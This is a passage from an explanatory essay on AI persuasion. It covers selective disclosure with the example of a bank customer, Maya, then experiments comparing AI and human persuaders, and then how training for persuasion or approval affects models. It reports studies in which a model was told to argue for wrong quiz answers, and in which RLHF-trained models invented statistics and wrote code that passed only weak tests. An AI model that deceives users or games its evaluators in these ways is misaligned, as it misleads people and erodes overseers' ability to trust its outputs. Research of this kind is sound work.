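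The model depends on honest reporting, which is sometimes realistic. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the persuader gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game between the same two parties, so the prosecutor can win at most 60 convictions from a rational judge who understands the situation.

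The ceiling disappears if she misunderstands the investigation, for example by believing that it always finds the truth. The prosecutor could then order tests that come back "guilty" for everybody and report every result honestly, and she would convict all 100.

### Four facts out of ten

People who take advice are often more like this second judge. Suppose an adviser at Maya's bank knows ten true, equally important facts about the risky fund, five in favour of buying it and five against. He shows her four of the facts in favour. Before the meeting, Maya thought the fund was equally likely to be an ordinary one, with five facts on each side, or a good one, with nine in favour and one against.

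If she assumes that he picked the four facts at random, she will calculate that the chance of all four being favourable is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7 for an ordinary fund, which is 1 in 42, or about 2.4 per cent. For a good fund, it is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7, or 60 per cent. Four favourable facts are therefore about 25 times as likely if the fund is good, so she becomes 96 per cent sure that it is.

But if she knows that the adviser always shows four favourable facts, she realises that he could have found four for either kind of fund. She would have seen the same thing in both cases, so her probability stays at 50 per cent.

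Both versions of Maya reason perfectly from the same four true sentences. The first ends up badly wrong because she assumes the adviser's four facts were typical of the ten, which he never said. If he meant her to assume this, he deceived her without saying anything false.

People seem to need to know quite exactly how evidence was selected before they correct for the selection. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each participant a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed the participant every red ball but only about one blue ball in ten. The participant then guessed how many balls in the urn were red. Participants who knew this rule guessed 60 in 31.3 per cent of rounds, close to the true rate of one third.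 Those who did not know that any balls were hidden guessed 60 in 56.6 per cent of rounds.

A third group knew that some balls were hidden but not which ones, and did hardly any better, at 53.1 per cent. They were just as confident as the people who knew the rule, even though many of them saw samples that were almost entirely red and knew that no urn was more than 60 per cent red.

Not everyone corrects for selective information, even when they know exactly how it was selected. In Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), participants estimated the average of six random numbers. They saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then saw mainly the numbers that agreed with their guess. Everyone had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting. A substantial fraction still averaged the numbers on the screen and ignored the rest. A reminder to think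 about the unseen numbers cut this neglect by about half, which suggests that many people could have corrected for the selection but hadn't thought to. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that their own participants did better because their problem was simpler.

A warning that AI "may be biased" is therefore like the vague hint about hidden balls. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests a general warning like this and one that also names the position the chatbot is promoting.

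### Can a sceptical listener force the facts out?

A listener who knows that facts are missing can infer something from their absence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a seller who may withhold information but cannot misreport it, and a buyer who can tell when something is missing. Suppose that every fund has a safety rating from 1 to 10. A bank with a fund rated 10 will publish the rating. Buyers can then infer that any fund without a published rating is a 9 at best, so banks with 9s publish too, because buyers would otherwise assume their funds were worse. The same reasoning applies to the 8s, and so on down the scale. In equilibrium, buyers assume that an unpublished rating is the lowest possible, so sellers gain nothing by withholding it.

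This is an encouraging result, because it means that scepticism alone can defeat selective evidence. But it depends on several conditions.

Buyers have to know when a bank is withholding a rating. Suppose that ratings are evenly spread from 1 to 10, but half of all funds have never been rated, and those funds are just as good on average, at 5.5. A bank can then hide a bad rating by letting its fund pass for an unrated one. If banks withhold ratings of 1 to 4, the average quality of all funds without a published rating is about 4.6, so banks prefer to publish a rating of 5 or more and hide a rating of 4 or less. Buyers value the funds without a published rating correctly on average, but they can't tell a fund rated 1 from an unrated one.

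Buyers also need enough time and attention. Milgrom analyses a version in which the buyer can take in only some of the facts and the seller reports the most favourable ones. A rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. This keeps her from being fooled, but she doesn't learn the missing facts. Maya is in this position if the bank's app has room for only four facts and she knows how the bank chooses them.

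Buyers also have to be sceptical enough, and many people aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory version of the game and found that senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Finally, buyers must know the seller's objective to work out which facts the seller would hide, and they cannot do this when the objective is itself hidden. The bank's chatbot meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody can say how many relevant facts a language model could have produced, so Maya cannot tell whether any are missing, and she has no particular reason to think that the chatbot would hide the bad news about the risky fund rather than the steady one.

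### Advocates and advisers

None of this makes one-sided persuasion wrong in general. A defence lawyer would be doing her job badly if she gave equal time to the evidence against her client, and voters don't expect an election leaflet to list the other party's achievements. People know what lawyers and campaigners are trying to achieve, so they can allow for it.

In courts and elections, each advocate also faces an opponent. A rival of the bank, for example, might show Maya up to four facts *against* the risky fund. He will easily find four if the fund is ordinary, but only one exists if it is good. Maya learned nothing from the bank's adviser once she knew how he chose his facts, but she can tell whether the fund is good from how many facts the rival shows her. Two biased advocates can leave her better informed than one, provided that each knows the facts and neither can lie.

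Selection is also unavoidable. Any short answer leaves out some relevant facts, and a persuader's selection may not differ much from an honest informer's when most of the evidence supports one side. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared versions of a chatbot that discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. The version that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without any instruction to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, with no detectable difference from the version that was trying to persuade. A version that tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments lowered belief by only 3.8 points. In that setting, most of the effect came from the facts, and the aim behind them made little difference. This is less comforting when the evidence is mixed, because it suggests that whoever chooses the facts has most of the influence.

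People consult an adviser, unlike an advocate, to save themselves the trouble of hearing both sides, and usually nobody else is there to argue the other side. The client reasonably assumes that the facts are a fair selection, because that is what an adviser is supposed to provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about exaggerating the merits of one option, which probably works best on someone who expects objective advice. Maya would stay at 50 per cent if she read the four sentences in an advertisement, but would move to 96 per cent if she heard them from someone she thought was neutral.

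Knowing that a bank's chatbot is there to sell the bank's products doesn't tell Maya which fund the bank would rather she bought, because both funds are the bank's own. It may make her vaguely suspect bias, but a vague suspicion didn't help people in the urn experiment. The bank might reply that any sensible customer knows the chatbot is there to sell, and this does make it less like an independent adviser than it looks. General-purpose chatbots are a harder case, because someone who has spent a year asking one about recipes and tax forms has little reason to start treating it as an advocate when it recommends a fund.

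### Too many claims to check

A persuader can also make more claims than the listener has time to check, even when the listener knows exactly what the persuader wants. In the policy experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the AI made about 37 checkable claims in each one. If each claim took two minutes to look up, checking them all would take about 74 minutes. Conversations with more claims also tend to be more persuasive, so anyone who optimises for persuasion has a reason to add more.

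Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments, but their evidence on this is mixed. Opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if this were the explanation, the AI's effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, and they didn't. The researchers also point out that more information could leave citizens better informed, if it is accurate and people can absorb it, though people could equally end up "drowning in information" and unable to tell what matters most.

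A larger number of claims also makes selection harder to correct for. Enke found that people neglected the missing numbers more when the problem involved more numbers, even though working out what was missing was no harder. Thirty-seven claims look more complete than four. Spot checks give false reassurance, because if Maya looks up five of the 37 and all five are true, she has good evidence that the chatbot is accurate but has learned nothing about what it left out.

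A chatbot could even tell Maya everything and still mislead her. It could accurately state the chance of losing a quarter of her savings, but only once, between a paragraph on the fund's managers and another on its history. That would satisfy a rule requiring full disclosure, but Maya might not notice the risk and so fail to consider it.

People can be manipulated with true statements, so checking whether each sentence is true is a poor way to tell whether someone has been manipulated. Four accurate facts from a supposedly neutral adviser can leave a careful person almost certain of something false. An exaggerated advertisement may do little harm if the reader expects exaggeration. It matters more whether the listener knows what the persuader wants and how the persuader chose what to say. A developer could train a chatbot never to state a falsehood, and verify that it never did, without telling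 Maya either of these things.

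## How persuasive are AI systems, and why?

The strongest evidence that AI systems are more persuasive than human experts comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments in which AI and human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans before collecting data, which limited their freedom to pick the most favourable analysis afterwards. The conversations ran between October 2025 and May 2026, and the AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT‑5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

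### AI against expert humans

In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy stances without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. They were recruited through Prolific, a paid survey website, and earned about £12 an hour. The AI was instructed to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the team's earlier research. The human experts could research the issues beforehand and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

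| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 members of the public | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 people who came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 debaters of world championship standard | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 5.9 |
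| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the debaters, after training against the AI | 4.1 |

The humans were persuasive too. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI moved people by 13.9 points in the first two experiments, so the uncoached debaters must have moved them by about nine points. The AI did especially well with people who initially opposed the stance. After talking to the AI, 48 per cent of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. The researchers found no individual human who was more persuasive than the AI.

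Debaters who had lost to an AI still finished 4.1 points behind it after coaching, according to Clark in *Import AI 462*. The coaching let them chat with the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations.

The contest favoured the AI in some ways. Everything was in writing, while canvassers mostly talk to people. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that humans might do better in speech or face to face, though they cite recent studies in which video added little to the effect of text. The software also stopped people from pasting prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. The two partners were always strangers, so the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than somebody's doctor or oldest friend.

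### Why the AI does better

The AI wrote far more than the debaters, and far faster. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers had some of the AI persuaders aim for messages of 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, to match the debaters.

Models don't keep to word limits very well, so the researchers reset the target every day to bring the final average to 51 words. If the replies had averaged 60 words when 40 per cent of the data was in, the next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / (1 − 0.4) = 45 words.

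When slowed to human writing speed, the AI tied with the coached debaters, so at that speed it is about as persuasive as a very good human. The rest of its lead at full speed seems to come from how much more it can write in the same time.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the important feature of the AI's writing is the number of checkable claims, or claim density. The ordinary AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. The researchers compared the average number of claims with the average shift in opinion across 13 experimental conditions, some human and some AI. A fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation in opinion shift between conditions (R² = 0.89). This fell to 75% when they counted only the accurate claims, so the false ones seem to have contributed to persuasion as well.

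Claim density could also explain nearly all of the AI's lead over humans. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI's lead was 0.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 points in the AI's favour to 1.1 points in the humans' favour.

None of this proves that the claims cause the persuasion. A high R² is easier to get with only thirteen data points, each an average that hides most of the variation between individual people. A persuader who makes more claims also usually writes more words, answers faster and knows more about the subject, and any of these could be the real cause. Slowing the AI down was a proper randomised test, but it changed length, speed and claims at once.

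Two further findings support the claims explanation. Claims predicted persuasion better than words did when both were in the same model. Slowing the AI down lowered its ratings most for the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned, by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood people and how enjoyable it was fell by only six or seven.

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which collected 76,977 responses, add better evidence because they randomly assigned the AI's strategy. Telling a model to provide information produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that researchers developed for human persuaders did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies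 on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But an instruction to provide information could also improve the quality of a model's arguments, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

One experiment points slightly the other way. In *Just the Facts*, a version of the conspiracy-debunking chatbot had to keep its replies as short as possible, which halved the number of words and cut the claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. The short version was not detectably less effective. The best estimate was that it did 2.7 points better, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better.

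The conspiracy result is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that claim density increases persuasion. In the policy experiment, going from 12 claims to 37 increased persuasion by about 4 points, or roughly 2.6 points for each doubling. At that rate, cutting a third of the claims should reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, which is barely consistent with the conspiracy result. A decisive experiment would vary only the number of claims and keep the length and speed of the replies the same.

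A rival explanation is that AI sounds more certain. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more words like "completely" and "totally" than human persuaders did, which partly accounted for its success. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, however, the AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them did not reduce the AI's lead. Confident language may help some models, but it can't explain AI's persuasiveness in general.

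It is also unclear how much more persuasive a conversation is than a single message. In the 2025 political experiments, chatting with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. In the conspiracy research, a single message written for the individual believer had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full dialogue. A conversation probably helps, if only because it lets the persuader include more material.

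Larger models are only modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT‑4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Newer models may also make more claims when given the same prompt. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, which used the same persuasion prompt. The studies differed in other ways, so the model may not be the only reason.

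### Does it help to know the person?

Many people fear that AI will use what it knows about someone to find the argument that will persuade them. Such tailoring can make messages much more persuasive only if people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers disagree about whether they do.

In the largest test, personalisation made models only very slightly more persuasive. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with this information and nine further details, such as age and party, and built a reward model that used all of it to choose replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

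Other findings conflict with this. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT‑4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of written appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones only in the second study, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

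Personalisation can backfire even when it is accurate. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people were told about a fictional city planning flood barriers. They read an expert recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Some versions explained everything through the person's job or hobbies, and some were warm, with praise and emojis. The plain, neutral version persuaded people most. Tailoring or warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, but a version with both did about as well as the neutral one. In every version, most people who had first approved the experts' budget changed their decision after the chat.

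As Yazan and colleagues suggest, some of the conflict probably arises because "personalisation" covers everything from quoting a person's own reasons back to them to explaining flood barriers in terms of their hobby. They also mention a proposal that tailoring should use deeper traits, such as personality or moral values, because many people don't much care about their demographic group.

Another likely reason is that a chatbot with no file on someone can still adapt to what they type. If Maya says she is afraid of losing her savings, the bank's chatbot can address that fear without knowing her age or job. The figure of 0.43 points measures what advance information adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person, so it doesn't show that adapting is useless.

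There are also few good tests of personalisation, given how much it is debated. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly used personalisation.

### Donations, votes and quiz answers

Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in their fourth experiment because people give nothing up when they move a slider on a survey. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or a neutral chatbot, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

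Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Claude's lead over the canvassers was 10.8 pence in the first version of the paper, from June 2026, which is the figure Clark reported, and 14.7 pence in the revised version. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more. But giving up part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice, and the result may not carry over to a monthly direct debit.

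People's votes are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy instead of personality, and supplying facts was again among the best predictors of success.

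Chatbots moved people who opposed their candidate further than people who already supported the candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of political adverts in earlier elections. A chat of that length takes far more of a voter's attention than an advert, so the comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's advantage.

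About one in ten voters in Canada and Poland went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to The Spokesman-Review. The largest shift, which reached double digits, was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris but very little about the proposal. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects didn't depend on hiding that aim (Nature Asia, 2025).

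Political experiments usually have no agreed right answer. Liu and colleagues used a quiz instead, so they could compare persuasion towards the truth with persuasion away from it. In their main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer the human argued for. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

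| | Correct answers with truthful persuasion | Correct answers with deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2 per cent right. Claude was therefore better than the paid humans at both helping and misleading people.

Truth still had some advantage proportionally. People answering alone got 29.8 per cent of answers wrong, and truthful persuasion by Claude cut this by 12.2 percentage points, or about 41 per cent of their mistakes. Deceptive persuasion reduced their accuracy from 70.2 per cent by 15.1 points, or about 22 per cent of their correct answers. The rules banned web searches, so participants could only use their own knowledge to resist.

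Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. At first, people gave the answer Claude argued for about 13 percentage points more often than they gave the answer a human argued for. That lead fell by about one point per question, almost entirely when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. People seem to have become more wary after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. When people had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, how often they followed its later advice fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. Catching a human doing the same made no significant difference.

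The result varies with the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the earlier human persuaders, although it was better at persuading people to choose wrong answers (34.7 per cent success against 28.2). This comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude because those humans had taken part in a different experiment.

### How long does the effect last?

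Most, but not all, of the effect fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the same stances five to ten months after first doing so. On the opinions they re-rated, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

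A two-point effect after several months is large for one 14-minute conversation with a stranger, and it suggests that participants were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when people received a new £1 bonus and chose what share to give to the charity. This was true whichever persuader they had met. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance.

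Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the persuasive effect remained. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT‑4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained among voters. In the policy experiments, about a seventh remained after five to ten months. These figures come from different models and topics, but together they suggest that the effect fades steadily.

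A chatbot that someone uses every day could renew its influence before the effect fades, but whether this would happen is an open question. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed 770 people through repeated conversations about subjects like climate change and found that their convictions stayed fairly stable. People who trusted AI more and were more agreeable and extraverted were easier to persuade. So were people who enjoy thinking hard, which suggests that thoughtfulness alone may not protect against persuasion.

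### Outside the study

The experiments paid people to take part, but few people would otherwise choose to spend 14 minutes typing about a policy with an AI that disagrees with them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that pieces of online content differ far more in exposure than in persuasiveness, so a mediocre message that millions see can matter more than a brilliant one that hardly anyone reads. Voters in a real campaign can also close the chat, and they hear from the other side.

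Some writers conclude that AI persuasion has had little effect on the world so far. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of superhuman persuasion in the world, though it should be visible by now if it worked outside studies, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also thinks AI's advantage probably doesn't extend to the world at large, but warns that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

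Tadepalli's argument is stronger for election campaigns than for assistants. A campaign has to win people's attention, but a bank's chatbot or a general-purpose assistant already has it, because the user came to ask for something. An assistant's influence would also be hard to see from outside. If it moved a million people slightly towards one fund, each purchase would look ordinary.

### Persuasive is not yet manipulative

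These experiments mostly measure how well AI persuades and provide little evidence about whether its methods are fair. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, warns that people easily confuse persuasion with manipulation. An AI that wins an argument by knowing more relevant facts than a champion debater has not manipulated anybody. The quiz, however, clearly involved deception, because the researchers told Claude to argue for answers they knew were wrong.

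The policy experiments are harder to judge because nobody knows why making more claims persuades more people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim might shift people's views a little, as evidence should. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing most of them.

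Suppose Maya reads 37 claims in favour of the risky fund and decides to buy it. If the twelfth claim answered a real worry of hers, the chatbot helped her reason. If she stopped following at the tenth and was simply impressed that there were 27 more, the chatbot bypassed her judgement by giving her more claims than she could assess. Her rating would rise by the same number of points in both cases.

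## What does training for persuasion or approval do to a model?

A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings like Maya's cannot tell a good argument from an overwhelming one, because both raise the rating. The training therefore rewards whatever convinces people. The amount of harm depends on how often convincing arguments are also good, which can be expressed precisely with a little algebra.

### What selection does to quality

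Suppose every argument a chatbot could send has a quality T, how well it supports its conclusion, and an appeal M, everything else that makes it convincing, such as fluent wording, flattery or length. The listener experiences only the total, J = T + M. Assume that T and M are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve) with a mean of zero. Their standard deviations, σT and σM, measure how much arguments differ in quality and in appeal.

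The aim is to find E[T | J = j], the average quality of arguments whose convincingness is j. Consider T − bJ, which is what remains of quality after subtracting some multiple b of convincingness. Its covariance with J is σT² − b(σT² + σM²), and this is zero if b = σT²/(σT² + σM²). For normal variables built in this way, zero covariance implies independence, so the remainder averages zero at every value of J. Therefore

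E[T | J = j] = j · σT² / (σT² + σM²).

The fraction is the share of the variance in convincingness that comes from quality. If arguments vary as much in appeal as in quality, the fraction is one half, and an argument that people judge to be a 2 has an expected quality of 1. If the standard deviation of appeal triples, its variance rises ninefold and the fraction falls to one tenth. An argument that people judge to be a 2 then has an expected quality of only 0.2, though the listener would notice no difference between the two arguments.

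Training could produce arguments with a wider range of appeal by finding new ways to convince people. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the early research, Jones and Bergen (2024) noted that reinforcement learning has produced programs that play Go better than their developers can. They thought it might likewise produce arguments that work for reasons no human operator understands. The feedback would be easy to collect, since a company can record clicks, users' mood and whether they end up agreeing. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody optimises for it, would apply here.

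Under these assumptions, though, selecting convincing arguments never lowers their average quality. The most convincing of 12 random drafts is on average about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean in convincingness. If quality and appeal both have a standard deviation of 1, that draft has a convincingness of about 2.3 and a quality of about 1.15, compared with zero for a draft picked at random. If the standard deviation of appeal is 3, the winning draft's convincingness rises to about 5.2 and its quality falls to about 0.5, which is still better than a random draft. The formula therefore predicts that convincing arguments will be worse than they seem, but not that they will be worse than other arguments.

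Quality falls only if appeal and quality are negatively correlated, and strongly enough. With a correlation of ρ, the fraction becomes

(σT² + ρσTσM) / (σT² + σM² + 2ρσTσM).

When σT is 1, σM is 3 and ρ is 0.5, an argument judged to be a 2 has an expected quality of 0.38, nearly twice the figure without correlation. If ρ is −0.5, its expected quality is −0.14, so the convincing arguments are worse than average. When the two spreads are equal, the expected quality is 1 regardless of the correlation. Flattery can produce correlations of either sign, because people like replies that agree with them, and agreement correlates positively with quality when they are right and negatively when they are wrong.

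The assumption of bell curves also matters. If a few tricks work far better than a bell curve would predict, the most convincing arguments could persuade almost entirely through their appeal.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of optimised persuasion, a set of political experiments on 19 models published in *Science* in December 2025. They tried two training methods, imitating persuasive conversations and choosing among drafts, and got very different results.

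Imitation added only 0.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Having a reward model choose among 12 or 20 drafts of each reply added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. This selection method raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open model that is tiny by current standards, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT‑4o, so a persuader with little computing power could probably achieve the same result.

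Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average from the same selection. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, so there is less variation for the reward model to select from. This agrees with the algebra, since the best of 12 nearly identical drafts is barely better than the others.

The researchers also used a version of GPT‑4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. It scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

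| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, with the same later training | +1.8 | Higher in larger models |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Choosing the most persuasive draft (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT‑4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
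| Telling the model to use made-up information as well | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The researchers also used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt and training would persuade people most. Conversations using those combinations moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and moved those who had initially disagreed 26.1 points. They contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That is about seven false claims and sixteen true ones per conversation, compared with about one false and five true.

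The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion and not its cause. Telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive, and across the experiments the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A false claim seems to have worked about as well as a true one. If so, selecting for persuasion doesn't penalise falsehoods, and accuracy will fall whenever a model is asked for more facts than it can supply correctly. The small fall in accuracy when the reward model chose the drafts fits this explanation. If accuracy had been unrelated to everything else that made a draft convincing, selection would have left it unchanged or improved it.

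Persuasion and accuracy can also rise together. Among open models given the same later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, presumably because they had learned more facts. This pattern did not hold among commercial models. In one experiment, over 30 per cent of GPT‑4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT‑3.5, which is more than two years older. Every model in the study dates from May 2025 or earlier, and a current one may have learned enough about a policy to supply thirty true claims. The trade-off therefore looks like a common result of asking a model for more facts than it has learned, and better models could shrink it. They would still not be rewarded for including facts that support the other side, and a count of accurate claims doesn't measure that omission.

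### Training a model for approval

Most developers train models on approval without intending to make them persuasive. A model can win approval whether its answers are correct or only seem correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens in ordinary training. One small model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the model's reinforcement learning.

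Approval rose by between 6 and 14 points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. With a reward model based on general human preferences, they accepted 47 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 70 per cent afterwards. With a reward model built for this task, the share rose from 41 to 65 per cent. For wrong programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

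The trained models became better at defending mistakes. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained one sometimes invented nonsense or switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed its mistakes. The trained one argued consistently and invented authoritative-sounding statistics. The programs passed the few simple tests the students wrote, and their tangled code made the remaining faults hard to see. Training had rewarded similar behaviour, because the researchers simulated a hurried evaluator by giving full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests.

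The question-answering result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut passages to less than a tenth of their average length. In about 87 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. Neither model had much chance of identifying the right answer, so J in the formula barely depended on T, and the training could reward little except how good an argument sounded.

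When Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the models see the text. The model learned to give correct answers once a correct argument could earn a better score.

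This replication covered only one of the three set-ups and had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether people would still have accepted the remaining errors. The programming result is less doubtful. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. In a reply that appears with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team defends withholding the passage from the reward model, arguing that real evaluators often have no time to check a long article.

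They have a point about real evaluators, since a passage of that length takes perhaps fifteen minutes to read and their own participants had three. But even a hurried reader can look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when whatever gives the rewards cannot check the answers, but poor evidence about training in general.

### Users who reward bad advice

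A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average, but users reveal a good deal about themselves as they type.

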